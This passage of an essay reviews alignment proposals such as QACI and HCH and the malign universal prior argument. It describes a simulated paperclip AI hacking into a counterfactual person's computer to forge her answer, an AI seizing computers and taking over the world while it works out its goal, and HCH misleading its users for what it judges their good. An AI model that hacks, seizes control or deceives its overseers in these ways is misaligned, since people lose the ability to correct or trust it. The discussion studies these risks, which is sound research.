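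Cindy might also finish early if, as Leake suggests, her utility function can favour building a corrigible assistant instead of defining human values. The assistant would ask living people what they want and help them find a better scheme. If she could specify this in 100 days, a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 would leave a 99% chance that her notes are sound, and people in the real world could then correct later mistakes. This is the most promising reply to the problem of long chains, but it requires her to describe such an assistant in exact terms, which may be impossible.

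### Searches inside the hypothetical

A large group of well-meaning people can spread harmful ideas or select a useful program that nobody understands, as Christiano feared for HCH. QACI has fewer people working at once, but it lets such programs persist. Leake proposes letting the question file contain software, which each Cindy improves and passes on. After a few thousand days, there could be far more code than she can read in a day, and she would have to rely on tools that she understood only from the notes.

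Cindy's hypothetical world also contains other people, and a reader imagined one of them building an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI realises it is inside a simulation, breaks into Cindy's computer and replies in her place that the real AI should make as many paperclips as possible. Leake hoped that this would never happen on any simulated day. A thousand Cindys checking one another might help, but Leake conceded that such an AI could hack all of them. Leake had no remedy for strange ideas taking over the notes, but thought this unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

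Leake's main defence is that the interval lies in the past. The AI does not exist until Cindy's day is over, so it cannot flatter or threaten her into choosing an easy goal. Its best strategy should be to predict her as accurately as it can, because its score depends on what she would have written. Hubinger's oracle could influence the answer it had to match, because the engineer read its replies before she wrote that answer. Cindy's own notes, her software or other people in her world can still mislead her.

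The AI would also have to act before it knew the goal. In Leake's story, it first breaks into computers across the internet, takes over the world and may turn uninhabited land into computing equipment to improve its guess about Cindy. It does this carefully because it expects her to dislike damage. Another reader doubted it would be careful enough, and thought developers who could ensure such care would already have solved most of the alignment problem. An AI that could never be sure it had found the right Cindy might instead do nothing forever.

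### Hypotheses that want something

A mathematical definition of a counterfactual human needs a rule for predicting her. The usual idealized rule is the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) describes it as a method for assigning a probability to any string of symbols. It counts every program that could print the string, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The predictor discards programs that disagree with the data so far and uses the rest to forecast what comes next.

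*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* applies this to a counterfactual human. Someone will think in a sealed room for a year, and the predictor has to forecast what she will write. People act on the forecast without waiting for her.

In 2016 Christiano argued that this predictor could be malign. Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings could develop in a few of those universes. The beings might realise that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe output exactly the data that the predictor has already seen, followed by a false forecast when it matters. The correct program has to specify our laws of physics and the location of the sealed room. The beings' program might be shorter, because they could work out for themselves which rooms are worth imitating.

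*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether this could work. The beings would have to know how the predictor weighs its hypotheses, including theirs. If that took as much computation as the predictor uses, they could never find out, because they are only one small part of what it runs. In a reply, another participant argued that different algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ greatly in efficiency, so the beings could understand the predictor with a faster method than the one it uses.

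Another objection is that a correct predictor should take such beings seriously. If someone is probably running a simulation and intends to interfere, people should expect interference too. Cole Wyeth (2025) reports in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that he used to hold this view but has partly changed his mind. Others still think the danger is small. The list of posts *malign prior arguments* includes replies from 2018 to 2025, including one from 2022 whose title calls the malign prior "not a big deal".

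The universal prior is an ideal that nobody can compute, so a practical predictor might not have this weakness. But anyone who defines a goal mathematically still has to answer the objection, because the proposal's safety depends on the ideal being the right target. For QACI, the attackers would only need to stage a false version of Cindy's day. A reader suggested that in a large enough multiverse, aliens somewhere would be doing this for every possible random file. Leake was not confident that the original design would stop them.

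The imitation method of Cohen and colleagues deals with such hypotheses by asking the real human whenever plausible models disagree, which eventually exposes the ones that give false predictions. But nobody can ask a counterfactual human, so a malign hypothesis that has predicted everything correctly up to Cindy's real day will never be tested again and will keep its weight permanently.

The harm from malign hypotheses depends on how the AI combines them with the others. A critic of QACI considered a case where malign hypotheses have 5% of the weight. If the AI averages the scores from all its hypotheses, the malign ones influence every decision. He suggested that the AI instead choose one hypothesis at random and follow it throughout, which would give a 95% chance of a benign goal, but he was not sure this was safer.

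If scores must lie between 0 and 1, averaging them across hypotheses may be better than choosing one hypothesis at random. Suppose malign hypotheses have 5% of the weight. The benign hypotheses score two plans at 0.80 and 0.78, while the malign ones score them at 0 and 1 respectively. The averages are 0.760 and 0.791, so the malign hypotheses decide between two good plans. But a catastrophic plan that every benign hypothesis scores at 0 could average no more than 0.05, whereas random choice would give the malign hypotheses complete control one time in twenty. The limit protects people only if the benign hypotheses give catastrophic plans low scores, and the malign ones would give high scores to catastrophic plans that look harmless.

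### A trustworthy person who changes the subject

The person may remain trustworthy and still not do what her developers asked. The commenter who raised the trillion dollars gives an extreme example. HCH is asked "What is the capital of France?", and the human inside knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. A good person would reply "42", so an HCH that faithfully represents her would too, and it would fail at its task because of her values.

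A more likely case is that the developers choose their question poorly. If answering a better question would do a thousand times as much good as answering theirs, a person who cares about them has a reason to answer the better one, especially when her answer becomes an AI's goal. For example, if they ask for a utility function that will get a reservoir built cheaply, she might return one that protects the valley because she thinks the developers would agree if they knew what she knew.

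The paper's author replied that an obedient assistant would be enough for the first generation, since it could help researchers design something better. The commenter did not object to that aim but saw no argument that HCH would achieve it. The argument for trusting HCH is that it does what the human would do, but an obedient assistant would sometimes have to act differently.

This also makes malign behaviour harder to recognise. If HCH misleads its users, they cannot immediately conclude that it is working against them, because it may be doing what they would want if they understood the situation. Rejecting replies that stray from the question does not solve the problem either. If developers accepted only the names of cities, the person who wanted to send "42" would still look for a way to send it through her choice of city.
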